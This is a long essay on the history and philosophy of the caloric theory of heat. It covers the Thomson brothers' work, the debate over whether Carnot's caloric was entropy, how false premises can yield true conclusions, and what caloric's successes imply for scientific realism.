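Textbooks call this the Clausius–Clapeyron equation, and usually leave out J because they measure heat and work in the same unit. It differs from the caloric version only in having J/T in place of μ. James did not need to know that μ equals J/T, because his brother had found the value of μ at the freezing point from measurements on steam.

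### The size of the error

For one atmosphere of added pressure, James's engine takes in 4925 units of heat and does 0.087 × 2120, or 184, foot-pounds of work. Joule's rate of 772 foot-pounds per Fahrenheit unit is 1390 per centigrade unit, so the work uses up about 0.13 of a unit. The second lake should therefore receive 4924.87 units. If the cylinder gave out the full 4925, as James required, it would end up with up to two thousandths of a pound more ice than it started with, out of about 62 pounds.

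A reversible engine working across a small temperature difference dT turns the fraction dT/T of its heat into work. Here that fraction is 0.0075/273, or about one part in 36,000. The heat entering the engine is therefore almost equal to the heat leaving it, and multiplying either by μ gives nearly the same result. Rounding the answer to 0.0075 °C introduced an error more than a hundred times larger than the difference between the two results.

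The assumption causes larger errors over wider temperature ranges, where a caloric theorist adds up μ degree by degree. The table gives the error for the correct μ.

| Temperature range | Heat turned into work | Excess in the caloric estimate of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −0.0075 °C | 1 part in 36,000 | 1 part in 73,000 |
| 1 to 0 °C | 0.36% | 0.18% |
| 10 to 0 °C | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 100 to 0 °C | 27% | 16% |

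The larger error appeared when William applied his table of μ to real steam engines. He calculated that a unit of heat falling from 100 °C to 0 °C could yield 435.7 foot-pounds, but the true limit is about 375. One of his examples was a pumping engine at the Fowey Consols mine in Cornwall, with its boiler at about 140 °C and condenser at about 30 °C. In a trial it had reportedly done 253 foot-pounds of work per unit of heat, or 57.5 per cent of William's theoretical limit of 440. The correct limit is about 373, so the engine had reached 68 per cent and had less room for improvement than he thought.

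The freezing experiment could not have revealed this error, because William's measurements were uncertain by about one part in ten and he would have needed to detect a difference of one part in tens of thousands. The experiment supported Carnot's theorem, because a value of μ measured on steam had given the right answer for ice, but it did not support the conservation of heat. A reader could easily have thought it did, because William wrote in his report of 1850 that the lowering of the freezing point was a "rigorous consequence" of Carnot's fundamental axiom, the name he had given to the conservation of heat the year before.

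### The temperature scale of 1848

William had already used Carnot's theory to define temperature. Ordinary thermometers depend on the substance inside them. Equal steps on an air thermometer, for example, mark equal expansions of air, and another substance might expand differently. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William used Carnot's theorem to propose a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. A unit of heat falling through one degree in an ideal engine would yield the same work anywhere on the scale. He kept 0° and 100° at the freezing and boiling points of water.

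On the air thermometer, by contrast, a degree yields less work at high temperatures, because μ is J/T. Adding up J/T over a range of temperatures gives a logarithm, so the reading on William's scale is

100 × ln(T/273.15) / ln(373.15/273.15),

where T is the modern absolute temperature. By this formula 50 °C reads 53.9, while William's 1849 table of μ, based on imperfect data for steam, would make it 53.3. One of his degrees is about 0.85 °C near the freezing point and 1.16 °C near the boiling point. A temperature of −100 °C reads about −146, and absolute zero lies at minus infinity. William noted that −273° on the air thermometer could not correspond to any finite temperature on his scale, and thought this a natural way to represent infinite cold.

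When applied to more than one degree, William's definition depends on heat being conserved. He assumed that the same unit of heat passes down through every degree, so that a fall of 100 degrees yields 100 times as much work as a fall of one. But a reversible engine working across one of his degrees turns about 0.31 per cent of its heat into work and passes on the rest. After 100 such engines in a row, only 73 per cent of the original heat remains, and each engine does slightly less work than the one before.

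The scale was still usable, since each of its degrees corresponds to the same fraction of heat turned into work, whatever the substance. But it no longer had the simple meaning William had intended. In 1854 he and Joule replaced it with the modern definition, which uses the ratio of the heat a reversible engine gives out to the heat it takes in. The new scale agrees closely with the air thermometer and puts absolute zero at 0.

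### William Thomson between Carnot and Joule

When William Thomson published the 1848 scale and the 1849 account, he already had reasons to doubt that heat is conserved. He met Joule in June 1847 and soon accepted that friction in fluids produces heat. But he did not accept that an engine turns heat into work, and told Joule there was no evidence of heat ever disappearing. Joule replied in July that an electric current passing from bismuth to antimony cools the junction between them, which he took as heat turning into the power of the current. William acknowledged the force of this answer only in 1851.

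In October 1848, in a letter that Smith quotes, Joule argued that William's position was inconsistent. Suppose some fuel can warm 1000 pounds of water by one degree. If an engine uses up no heat, the same fuel can drive the engine, and the heat that comes out can still warm the water just as much. But the engine's work could also stir another 100 pounds of water, warming it by one degree through friction. The engine would then have manufactured heat, which Joule thought absurd.

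William wrote back that he admitted the force of another of Joule's objections, that Carnot's theory allowed power to be destroyed. His example was a cylinder of air colder than the sea. One could compress the air until it was as warm as the sea, then put it in the sea and let it expand to its original volume. This would yield more work than the compression had taken. Or one could leave the air in the sea to warm up, which would yield no work. The air ends in the same condition either way, and William could not say what had become of the work in the second case. He thought everyone would agree that the air absorbs the same amount of heat from the sea both times. Joule answered, correctly, that it absorbs more when it does work. William's belief came from the caloric theory, in which heat content is a state function.

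James had tried to reconcile the two views in his notebook in May 1848. When two lumps of clay collide and stick together, their total momentum stays the same but they can do less work. He suggested that heat might be like momentum, so that its quantity would stay the same while its power to do work was lost. He saw that this contradicted Davy's report of melting ice by friction, which implied that work had produced heat, and wrote, "Is the experiment to be trusted?"

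William listed Joule's discoveries in the 1849 account and then treated conservation of heat "as if its truth were thoroughly established", to avoid repeating his doubts. In an 1851 draft that Smith studied, William wrote that he had felt very great doubt about this axiom and had deliberately not committed himself. Smith finds this believable given the letters. The 1849 account is less neutral than the draft suggests, since William called the axiom the most probable basis for the theory.

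An appendix to the paper contained evidence for Joule's view. William calculated how much work it takes to produce a unit of heat by compressing a gas at constant temperature. In Carnot's theory this amount of work is μ times the absolute temperature, and nothing in the theory requires it to be constant. If heat and work are interchangeable at a fixed rate, it should equal J at every temperature. William's figures were 1357 foot-pounds at 0 °C, 1396 at 40 °C and 1431 at 100 °C, all within about 3 per cent of the modern value of J, 1401. They rose to 1578 at 230 °C, mainly because he had no measurements of the density of hot steam and had to estimate it from the gas laws, which give too low a value.

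Joule had suggested in a letter of December 1848 that μ varies inversely with absolute temperature, or equivalently that these figures should be constant. William instead compared them with Joule's three measurements on compressed air, which come to 1476, 1465 and 1368 foot-pounds. He pointed out that the smallest agreed almost perfectly with Carnot's theory, which gave between 1369 and 1379 at the temperatures of the experiments.

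In an 1850 memoir, reprinted in *The Mechanical Theory of Heat* (1867), Clausius took the values of Carnot's function μ that Clapeyron and William Thomson had calculated for various vapours and assumed that each equalled J/T, where J is the mechanical equivalent of heat and T is the absolute temperature. The resulting values of J lay between 416 and 462, expressed as the height in metres to which the heat that warms a quantity of water by 1 °C could lift that water. With a better estimate of the density of steam at 100 °C, he got 421. Joule had found 425 by measuring the heat of friction.

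## Whether Carnot's caloric was entropy

In 1865 Clausius gave the name *entropy* to the quantity whose change, in a reversible process, is the heat received divided by the absolute temperature. Several physicists have since argued that Carnot's reasoning was right if we read his "caloric" as "entropy". This substitution makes his account of ideal engines exact, but it fails when heat passes directly from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot's evidence that caloric is conserved came from experiments of that kind.

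### Entropy in an ideal engine

Suppose again that a reversible engine takes 100 joules of heat from a body at 400 K and gives heat to a body at 300 K. The entropy it takes in is 100/400, or 0.25 joules per kelvin (J/K). It gives out 75 joules, and 75/300 is also 0.25. Some of the heat disappears on the way through, but none of the entropy does. In general, an amount of entropy S brings in heat ST₁ and takes out heat ST₂, and the work is the difference:

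W = S(T₁ − T₂).

Here the work is 0.25 × 100, or 25 joules. The formula is the same as for a waterfall, with entropy in place of the weight of water and temperature in place of height. The work is exactly proportional to the fall in temperature, and one unit of entropy yields one joule per degree of fall at any temperature. Thomson wanted a unit of heat to have this property when he designed his temperature scale of 1848.

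Clapeyron's equation also becomes simpler. The caloric version, dp/dT = μL/Δv, required a separate value of μ for each temperature. If L is the entropy a substance takes in as it melts or boils, μ is 1 at every temperature and the equation is the modern one.

Even the idea that squeezing a gas turns latent caloric into sensible caloric is true of entropy. Apart from a constant, the entropy of a gram of air in J/K is 0.72 ln T + 0.29 ln v, where T is its absolute temperature and v its volume. When a bicycle pump halves the volume without losing heat, the second term falls by 0.20. The first term must rise by the same amount, so the air warms exactly as Poisson's adiabatic law predicts.

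The substitution also repairs Carnot's proof of his theorem. The supposed better engine would turn 100 joules of heat into 30 joules of work and pass on only 70 joules at 300 K, so 0.25 J/K of entropy would enter and only 0.233 J/K would leave. If entropy cannot be destroyed, the engine must give the cold body at least 0.25 J/K, which is 75 joules. A reversible engine running backwards takes only 75 joules out again, so the cold body loses nothing overall, and the extra 5 joules of work are created from nothing. This is the absurdity Carnot described. His proof requires only that caloric is never destroyed, not that it is never created. Entropy meets this requirement, by a form of the second law.

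### Callendar's proposal

Callendar (1910) made the first full case for this reading in *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle*. He taught physics at Imperial College in London and thought the usual definition of entropy, as an integral, meant nothing to the average student. He wrote that entropy was "merely caloric under another name". He proposed a unit called the carnot, the amount of caloric that does one joule of work per degree of temperature drop, which equals 1 J/K. Boiling a gram of water at 100 °C takes about 6 carnots, and melting a gram of ice takes 1.2.

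Callendar believed that Carnot had nearly found the right law. Carnot saw that if a gas's capacity for heat did not depend on its density, a unit of caloric would do the same work per degree at every temperature. A unit of entropy does this, but a unit of heat does not. Callendar blamed Delaroche and Bérard's faulty experiment on compressed air for leading Carnot away from this law. Meikle's law of 1826, that the specific heat of air is inversely proportional to its absolute temperature, is also true of entropy.

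Callendar thought the only defect in Carnot's theory was the assumption that ordinary calorimeters measure caloric. In *The Measurement of Heat and the Scope of Carnot's Principle*, Lunn (1919) agreed that most of Carnot's propositions are correct if "caloric" is read as entropy. He thought Carnot's one important error was to use numbers that experimenters had obtained by measuring heat.

The error was more serious than a confusion of units. One fixed factor converts feet to metres, whereas a calorie at 0 °C carries more entropy than a calorie at 100 °C. In Callendar's own example, steam condenses at 100 °C on one side of a metal partition while ice melts at 0 °C on the other, and no heat escapes. Each gram of steam melts about 6.8 grams of ice. The steam gives up 6 carnots and the ice receives 8.17, so the entropy increases by more than a third as the heat crosses the partition.

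Callendar accepted that caloric is created here and kept only the rule that its total never falls. But a substance that anyone can make by putting something hot against something cold is very different from Lavoisier's conserved fluid. *On the structure of Carnot's theory of heat* (Lervig, 1972) describes how Carnot's theory and thermodynamics differ over such processes. In Carnot's theory caloric is conserved and some capacity for work vanishes, which was the loss that troubled Thomson, whereas in thermodynamics energy is conserved and entropy increases.

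### "Calorique" and "chaleur"

Callendar was mainly concerned with how physicists ought to describe heat. In 1954 the American chemist Victor La Mer made the stronger claim that Carnot himself had meant entropy by *calorique* and heat by *chaleur*, and had at least an intuitive idea of entropy. Carnot's translators often rendered both French words as "heat". One piece of evidence for La Mer's reading was that Carnot wrote of a *chute de calorique*, a fall of caloric, and never of a *chute de chaleur*. *Quiet Lasers* (2009) quotes the same observation from a textbook by Zemansky and Dittman, and also takes Carnot's *calorique* to be entropy.

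Thomas Kuhn, later famous as a historian and philosopher of science, replied in 1955 by pointing to a footnote in which Carnot says he uses the two words interchangeably. Nava Reza (2004), in *Algunas consideraciones físicas, históricas y pedagógicas sobre la termodinámica de Carnot*, follows the dispute through the *American Journal of Physics*. Meyn (2024), in *A Contemporary View on Carnot's Réflexions*, quotes the footnote in translation: "we employ these two expressions indifferently". The footnote also refers readers to elementary textbooks for the meaning of such terms and mentions the calorimeter as the way to measure both quantities.

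La Mer answered that interchangeable words need not mean the same thing. At a single temperature, he argued, one can swap heat and entropy, much as one can swap mass and weight where gravity is constant. He added that Carnot had defined a unit for each, the *calorique* that melts a kilogram of ice and the *chaleur* that warms a kilogram of water by one degree. Kuhn checked the book and found that Carnot had mentioned melting ice only as an illustration, which La Mer had turned into a definition by omitting the words "for example". He also found that La Mer had inserted phrases about equal quantities of *calorique* into Carnot's descriptions of engines.

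Kuhn was right about the wording, but his objection about specific heats matters more because it does not depend on vocabulary. Carnot calculated quantities of caloric from specific heats measured with calorimeters. Reading caloric as entropy would require replacing those figures, so the reading works only where Carnot drew no numerical conclusions. Even with new figures, his law that specific heat rises with the logarithm of the volume would be as false for entropy as it is for heat.

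Carnot's conclusion that a fall of caloric produces more work at low temperatures is also hard to reconcile with La Mer's view. The conclusion is true if caloric means heat but false if it means entropy, because the same fall of entropy produces the same work at every temperature.

### Entropy as heat in the classroom

The idea has had more success in teaching. In the title of a 1985 article, the German physicist Gottfried Falk described entropy as a resurrection of caloric. The Karlsruhe Physics Course, a school textbook that Meyn recommends, introduces entropy as the quantity of heat. *Heat Engines and the Caloric Theory of Heat*, a chapter of the textbook *The Dynamics of Heat*, does the same with more mathematics.

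Herrmann and Pohlig (2021), in *Which Physical Quantity Deserves the Name "Quantity of Heat"?*, list what people expect of a quantity of heat. A body should contain a definite amount of it, and two bodies together should contain the sum. Adding some should usually make a body hotter, or otherwise cause a change such as boiling. It should flow unaided from warm bodies to cold ones, and flames and friction should generate it. Entropy meets all these requirements, but heat in the modern sense does not, because no body contains a definite amount of it.

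The outcome depends on the list. It includes generation by friction, which caloric theorists struggled to explain away, but omits a rule they relied on, Black's rule that the cold body gains exactly what the hot one loses. Herrmann and Pohlig therefore have a good argument that entropy resembles the everyday idea of heat, but it does not show that entropy is what Black or Carnot called caloric.

In Meyn's own lessons, the teacher begins by mixing similar amounts of ice and boiling water. A student who expects a temperature near 50 °C finds the mixture ice cold. Meyn explains that entropy has left the hot water and melted the ice. He admits that this ignores the entropy created by mixing, but thinks no student would raise the point.

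Black did nearly the same experiment with equal masses, and his mixture ended at 50 °F, or 10 °C. For a kilogram of each, the hot water loses about 1150 J/K of entropy and the ice gains about 1370 J/K. Black could calculate the latent heat of ice because the heat lost equals the heat gained. If he had been measuring entropy, the gain would have exceeded the loss by almost a fifth.

### Mixing water and running an engine

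A simpler case separates the two quantities completely. If a kilogram of water at 80 °C is mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C in an insulated jug, the mixture settles at 50 °C. If the two kilograms are instead kept apart and a reversible engine runs between them until their temperatures are equal, they end at 48.6 °C, because some of the heat has become work. In either case, the entropy of each kilogram changes by 4186 × ln(T₂/T₁), where 4186 is the specific heat of water in joules per kilogram per kelvin, and T₁ and T₂ are the initial and final absolute temperatures.

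| | Mixing | Reversible engine |
|---|---|---|
| Final temperature | 50.0 °C | 48.6 °C |
| Heat lost by the hot water | 125.6 kJ | 131.4 kJ |
| Heat gained by the cold water | 125.6 kJ | 119.7 kJ |
| Entropy lost by the hot water | 372 J/K | 390 J/K |
| Entropy gained by the cold water | 408 J/K | 390 J/K |

Mixing the hot and cold water conserves heat but creates about 36 J/K of entropy. Running an engine between them uses up 11.7 kJ of heat and leaves the total entropy unchanged. A caloric theorist would expect the cold water to gain what the hot water lost in both cases, and so would predict a final temperature of 50 °C each time, but neither heat nor entropy is conserved in both.

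*2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Reflexions'* (2025) rejects the entropy reading by comparing a Carnot engine with a heat exchanger. In the engine, some of the caloric turns into work while entropy stays the same. In the exchanger, where a hot fluid warms a cold one through a wall, caloric stays the same while entropy increases, so caloric cannot be entropy. But a premise of this argument is that caloric is heat. Carnot believed that an engine gives out all the caloric it takes in, and someone who started from that belief could just as easily prove that caloric is not heat.

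Carnot used the word "caloric" for what the cold body receives both by direct contact and through an engine. He wrote that the condenser water in a steam engine takes up the caloric from the fire "as if it had been placed directly over the furnace". Suppose 100 joules of heat leave a body at 400 K, and the cold body is at 300 K. The cold body receives 100 joules of heat and 0.33 J/K of entropy by direct contact, but only 75 joules and 0.25 J/K through a reversible engine. The engine delivers less of both, so Carnot's sentence is false whether caloric means heat or entropy.

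### What "caloric" referred to

The weightless fluid called "caloric" does not exist. It is less clear what, if anything, the word referred to when it meant the quantity that Black and Carnot were reasoning about. According to Lunn, "quantity of heat" was a vague idea that later split into two precise ones, as "quantity of motion" had split into momentum and kinetic energy.

Lunn compares this with a balloon of air rising through water, where the mass of the air corresponds to heat and its volume to entropy. If the balloon is sealed, the mass stays the same and the volume grows as the pressure falls. If air escapes at a suitable rate, the volume stays the same and the mass falls. Someone who spoke only of the "amount of air" could say in both cases that it had not changed, and would be right about the mass in the first case and the volume in the second.

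On this view, whether a statement about caloric is true depends on what its author applied it to. Black's rule for mixing is true of heat, and Carnot's claim that a reversible engine gives out all the caloric it takes in is true of entropy. An argument goes wrong when it uses the word for both, as Carnot's did when he cited calorimeter experiments to support a claim about engines. Kuhn concluded that Carnot's concept of entropy was inseparable from his concept of heat and incompatible with it.

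## How a false premise can yield a true conclusion

Carnot's argument about engines was faulty, but its conclusion was true. Nothing in logic rules this out. Aristotle, in *Prior Analytics*, gave an example in the fourth century BC:

Every man is a stone, and every stone is an animal.

Therefore every man is an animal.

Both premises are false and the conclusion is true, yet the argument is *valid*, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. A valid argument can have a true conclusion without having true premises, so the fact that men are animals, for example, does not show that they are stones.

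If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, but a false premise does not make the conclusion false. For example, the premises that all men are stones and all stones are animals are both false, yet they validly imply that all men are animals, which is true. Someone who finds out that men are not stones loses this reason for thinking that men are animals, but may have better ones. Aristotle wrote that a conclusion drawn from false premises can be true "only in respect to the fact, not to the reason".

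If "caloric" means heat throughout, Carnot's proof is valid in the strict sense that its conclusion follows from its premises. An engine that always gave out all the heat it took in would obey his theorem. Joule's experiments refuted the premise that engines do this, so the proof no longer supported the theorem, but the experiments were not evidence that the theorem was false.

Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, describes a similar case in astronomy. Johannes Kepler believed that planets stop unless something pushes them, and that rays from the sun sweep them round. He concluded that the sun must spin in the same direction as the planets orbit, and faster than any of them orbits. Observers of sunspots found in 1611 and 1612 that the sun does spin. But no such rays exist, and the sun would attract the planets just as well if it did not spin. An astronomer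 who rejected the rays in 1610 would have had no reason to believe that the sun spins, but also no reason to deny it.

Aristotle also saw that it can matter how false a premise is. If all whales are mammals and all mammals live in the sea, then all whales live in the sea. The second premise is false of horses but true of whales, the only mammals the argument concerns. If no mammals lived in the sea, the conclusion would have to be false. The premise that heat is conserved is also only partly false. It fails for engines but holds when Black mixes hot and cold water.

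### Five routes from caloric to the truth

Reasoning about caloric reached true results by five routes.

1. The argument needs only a weaker claim, which the false theory shares with the true one. Laplace's formula for the speed of sound requires air to have two different specific heats and no time to exchange heat, and both theories allow this.
2. The premise is false, but by too little to matter in the range where the reasoner uses it. James Thomson's ice engine turns only about one part in 36,000 of its heat into work, so he could assume that it used up none and still get the freezing point right.
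3. Two errors cancel. Laplace's false assumption about heat content would have made γ equal to 1, but faulty measurements raised his answer to 1.5, close to the true 1.40.
4. The proof fails, but a different premise restores the conclusion. Carnot's theorem does not follow from the conservation of heat, which is false, but it does follow from the second law of thermodynamics.
5. The words fit another, real quantity. Carnot's claim that a reversible engine gives out all the caloric it takes in is false of heat and true of entropy.

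A false premise can lead to a true conclusion in several ways within a single derivation. James Thomson's prediction relied on both a small error and Carnot's theorem, which had no sound proof in 1849.

Errors can cancel by coincidence or for a reason. Nothing in Laplace's calculation made his two errors match in size. Kepler's errors did match when he derived his law that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Lyons recounts that Kepler assumed a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the sun, which would make the time it spends on each short stretch of its orbit proportional to that distance. He used the area swept out as the sum of these distances, though he knew this was not quite correct.

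Both steps in Kepler's derivation of the area law ignore the angle at which the planet's path crosses the line to the sun. His rule for speed is true only of the part of the motion at right angles to that line, and the area swept out also depends only on that part. The two errors cancel everywhere on the orbit, so the law is exact, but correcting only one of them would have made the law wrong.

Newton later used Kepler's laws, which are themselves slightly false, to arrive at his law of gravitation, under which all bodies attract each other. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that if Newton's law is correct, Kepler's laws must be false, because the planets also pull on the sun and on one another. The errors are small because the sun is so much heavier than the planets. A false premise can therefore lead to a theory that contradicts it and explains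 why it was nearly right.

### The replacement test

One can test how a result depends on a suspect premise by deleting the premise, or replacing it with a better one, and deriving the result again. Aristotle discussed an early related test for proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes a claim, derives something absurd, and rejects the claim. According to Aristotle, opponents often objected that the claim was a "false cause", because the absurdity followed from the other assumptions without it.

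To test how a result depends on a false premise, one can remove or replace the premise and see whether the result stands, changes slightly, needs a new premise or collapses. The physicists who replaced the caloric theory applied this test to Carnot's work. One of Thomson's stated aims in 1851 was to rework Carnot's conclusions under the opposite hypothesis about heat.

If a result of caloric theory can still be derived without the false premise that heat is conserved, the premise was unnecessary. This is true of Laplace's formula for the speed of sound and of Poisson's adiabatic law, which Clausius derived again without that premise.

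A single derivation without the premise shows that the result does not need it. Showing that a premise is indispensable is harder, because someone may later derive the same result without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reports a related point from the philosopher Peter Vickers, that one can show an assumption was inessential without deciding which of the others were essential.

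If replacing a false premise with the true one changes the result only slightly, the false premise is a good approximation in that range. The conservation of heat is a good approximation for small engine cycles because, as Clausius found, when the cycle gets smaller, the heat the engine converts to work shrinks faster than the heat that passes through it.

For a large temperature difference, William Thomson gave an exact correction in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852). Suppose the caloric theory, with the correct value of Carnot's function, predicts that an engine can do work equal to a fraction x of the heat it takes in. The true limit is

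1 − e^(−x),

where e is about 2.718. When x is very small, the two are almost equal. But between 800 K and 290 K, x is 1.01, so a caloric theorist would expect 101 units of work from 100 units of heat. The true limit is 64.

If the result needs a new premise in place of the original, its success supports only the new one. Carnot's theorem is an example, with the second law as the new premise. The new premise must have some independent support, since otherwise one could rescue any result by adopting the result itself as a premise. The philosopher Stathis Psillos includes this restriction in his test for whether a hypothesis was essential to a prediction. According to the test, which Lyons quotes, a hypothesis is essential if the prediction does not follow without it and no other available hypothesis could take its place. Any such alternative must be independently motivated and not made up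 to fit the prediction.

Lyons objects that Psillos does not say when the alternative has to be available, and that whether a hypothesis can be replaced has no bearing on whether it led a scientist to the prediction. The second objection is correct, so the replacement test can establish only what a result depends on logically. A premise that the derivation does not need may still have led the discoverer to the result.

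The last possibility is that the result fails. Clausius found an example in saturated steam, which is steam on the point of condensing, like that in a boiler. Physicists wanted to know what happens to such steam when a piston compresses it in a vessel that lets no heat through.

One can turn a gram of water at 100 °C into saturated steam at 101 °C in two ways. The first is to boil the water at 100 °C and then warm the steam by a degree, compressing it so that it stays saturated. The second is to warm the water by a degree and then boil it at 101 °C. If heat content is a state function, both ways take the same total heat. Regnault's measurements showed that the second way takes 0.305 units more heat than boiling the water at 100 °C without warming the steam, where one unit warms a gram of water by one degree. So the steam would need 0.305 units of heat to stay saturated as it warmed. In an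 insulated vessel it could not get this heat, and some of the steam would condense.

Clausius replaced the premise. Water boiling at 101 °C pushes the piston out against a higher pressure, which takes more work and therefore more heat. The two ways of making the steam differ by about 1.44 units of heat. Subtracting this from 0.305 gives −1.13, so the steam has to lose 1.13 units to stay saturated as it warms. In an insulated vessel it cannot lose this heat, so compression makes it too hot to condense, while expansion makes some of it condense.

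Most physicists believed the opposite, as Clausius acknowledged, but he knew of no experiment that contradicted his conclusion. He cited the French engineer Pambour, who had found that the steam leaving a locomotive was always at the saturation temperature for its pressure. By the old reasoning, steam that had expanded in the cylinder should have come out hotter than that.

A result that can't be derived without the false premise may still be true, like Kepler's conclusion that the sun spins, but its truth is then no evidence that the argument was sound. Laplace's value of 1.5 for γ is such a result, or nearly so, since the measurements he used do not determine γ without his false assumption.

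Of the five caloric successes, better data would have overturned only Laplace's value of γ. The freezing-point calculation works for a small temperature difference, but the same method overstates the work of an engine with a large one. Reading caloric as entropy fails when heat passes directly from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot's theorem holds at every temperature and for every substance. The formula for the speed of sound holds for any value of γ and fails only at frequencies so high that heat has time to escape.

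### Dividing the credit for a success

Replacing a premise shows whether a result depends on it. Probability can then show how much a successful prediction should raise confidence in each part of a theory.

Let A be the hypothesis that sudden compression warms air by the amount Laplace calculated, and let B be the hypothesis that heat is a conserved fluid. Suppose someone gives each a probability of 0.5 and considers them independent. Let E be the observation that the speed of sound exceeds the value from Newton's formula by the factor Laplace predicted. E is certain if A is true and has a probability of 0.1 if A is false. These numbers are only for illustration.

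The table works this out for 200 imaginary cases.

| | Cases | Cases in which E occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 50 | 50 |
| Only A true | 50 | 50 |
| Only B true | 50 | 5 |
| Neither true | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 110 |

Observing E leaves 110 cases. A is true in 100 of them, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.91. B, the claim that heat is a fluid, is true in 55, so its probability stays at 0.5. Both are true in 50, so the probability of the whole theory rises from 0.25 to 0.45, even though E is no evidence about whether heat is a fluid.

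Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. If a hypothesis entails an observation, so does that hypothesis combined with any other claim. On a simple view of evidence, in which an observation supports whatever entails it, the speed of sound would support the combined claim that compression warms air and the moon is made of cheese.

Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, show that the problem persists when one measures support by probability, but in a milder form. The combined claim does gain support. On two of three common measures, however, it gains less than the original hypothesis does. In the example, the measures give these results:

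| Measure of support | A alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Probability of E if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false | 10 | 2.5 |
| Probability after E, divided by probability before | 1.82 | 1.82 |

Not everyone accepts this as a solution. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) calls the tie on the last measure disturbing and maintains that even the other measures hardly solve the real problem. *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* instead rejects the intuition that the combined claim should gain nothing, which is what causes the trouble. This seems right for the example above. Observing E rules out 90 of the 200 cases, and A and B were not both true in any of those, so the share of remaining cases in which both are true rises, but it would be a mistake to credit B with the increase.

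*Irrelevant Conjunction* extends the problem to evidence against a hypothesis. If E does not occur, A is false, and its probability falls from 0.5 to 0. The probability of A and B together falls from 0.25 to 0. Adding B therefore halves the drop in probability, even though the observation refutes the combined claim as completely as it refutes A.

The example assumes that A and B are independent, which a caloric theorist could reasonably have disputed. Latent caloric explained why compression warms air, so the warming might seem more likely if caloric exists. Hawthorne and Fitelson's result still holds with such a link, as long as B makes no further difference to the probability of E once A is true. Suppose that B has a probability of 0.7 if A is true and 0.3 if A is false. Observing E then raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.66.

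The measured speed of sound supported the caloric theory, but only by making it more likely that air warms when compressed. That support disappears if a rival theory explains the warming equally well, as the theory of heat as molecular motion does. In 1816 nobody had developed that rival far enough to compete, so Laplace had some reason to count the speed of sound in favour of caloric, though much less than he supposed.

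He would have had more reason if the derivation had needed caloric. Suppose E is certain when A and B are both true, and otherwise has a probability of 0.1. Observing E then raises the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.85. A physicist who knew only Laplace's own argument might well have reasoned this way. But a derivation without caloric shows that A alone makes E certain, so B returns to 0.5, still assuming that A and B were independent at the start. The replacement test shows how probable the observation would be if the suspect premise were false and the rest of the theory true, which is the most important figure in the calculation.

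### Dividing the blame for a failure

Duhem considered the opposite case, in which a prediction fails. He argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself, because every prediction depends on a group of hypotheses, including those that explain how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

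Duhem's main example was the speed of light in water. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many physicists concluded that light cannot consist of projectiles. Duhem replied that the experiment had refuted only Newton's whole system, which included assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles. He thought that with enough effort, physicists could have built a different projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result. The failure of Newton's system also did not prove the only available alternative, that light is a wave in a medium, because nobody could be sure they had thought of every possibility. James Clerk Maxwell later proposed that light is an electrical disturbance.

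When a prediction fails, probability can show which of its premises is more likely to be false. Suppose that the prediction requires both A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. After the failure, both fall to 0.33. But if A started at 0.9 and B at 0.5, A falls only to 0.82, while B falls to 0.09, so the failure counts mostly against the hypothesis that was already in doubt. Duhem wrote that a physicist who blames one hypothesis is relying on his confidence in all the others, and that his conclusion is only as good as that confidence.

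Newton's formula for the speed of sound illustrates a further difficulty. Its false premise was that temperature stays constant. Hardly anyone had stated this assumption, so nobody thought to blame it for the error.

The caloric theorists had stated all their assumptions about γ, the ratio of a gas's specific heats, but they rejected the wrong one. Given the gas law, a γ of 1.40 meant that either the specific heats of air varied or its heat content was not a state function. Laplace and Meikle both gave up the assumption that the specific heats were constant, which was very nearly true, and kept the false assumption that heat content was a state function.

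## The philosophical dispute over what caloric's successes show

Neither the success nor the failure of a prediction shows which of the assumptions behind it was responsible. The caloric theory was false, yet it led to results that physicists still teach. Either its success came from some part of it that was true, or success is poor evidence of truth, in which case the success of present-day theories is poor evidence for them too.

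### The no-miracles argument and Laudan's list

*Scientific realism* is the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, even in what they claim about things nobody can see, such as atoms. Its main support is the *no-miracles argument*. As Votsis and Schurz summarise it, a theory's success in explaining and predicting would be an enormous coincidence unless the theory had got something right about the world. Realists reason like a visitor who finds twenty addresses in a row with the same street map and concludes that the map is roughly accurate.

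The American philosopher Larry Laudan attacked this reasoning in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, the ether and caloric. The list also includes caloric's old rival, the theory that heat is a vibration. He claimed that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to real things, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not.

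This is weak as a count of theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody knows where the ratio of six to one comes from, or how to count theories. It also describes an objection by Peter Lewis that applies even if the ratio is correct. If only 20 theories in 1,000 are true, and all of those succeed along with 5 per cent of the false ones, then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed. Most of the successful theories are false, but a successful theory still has a 29 per cent chance of being true, compared with 2 per cent for theories overall.

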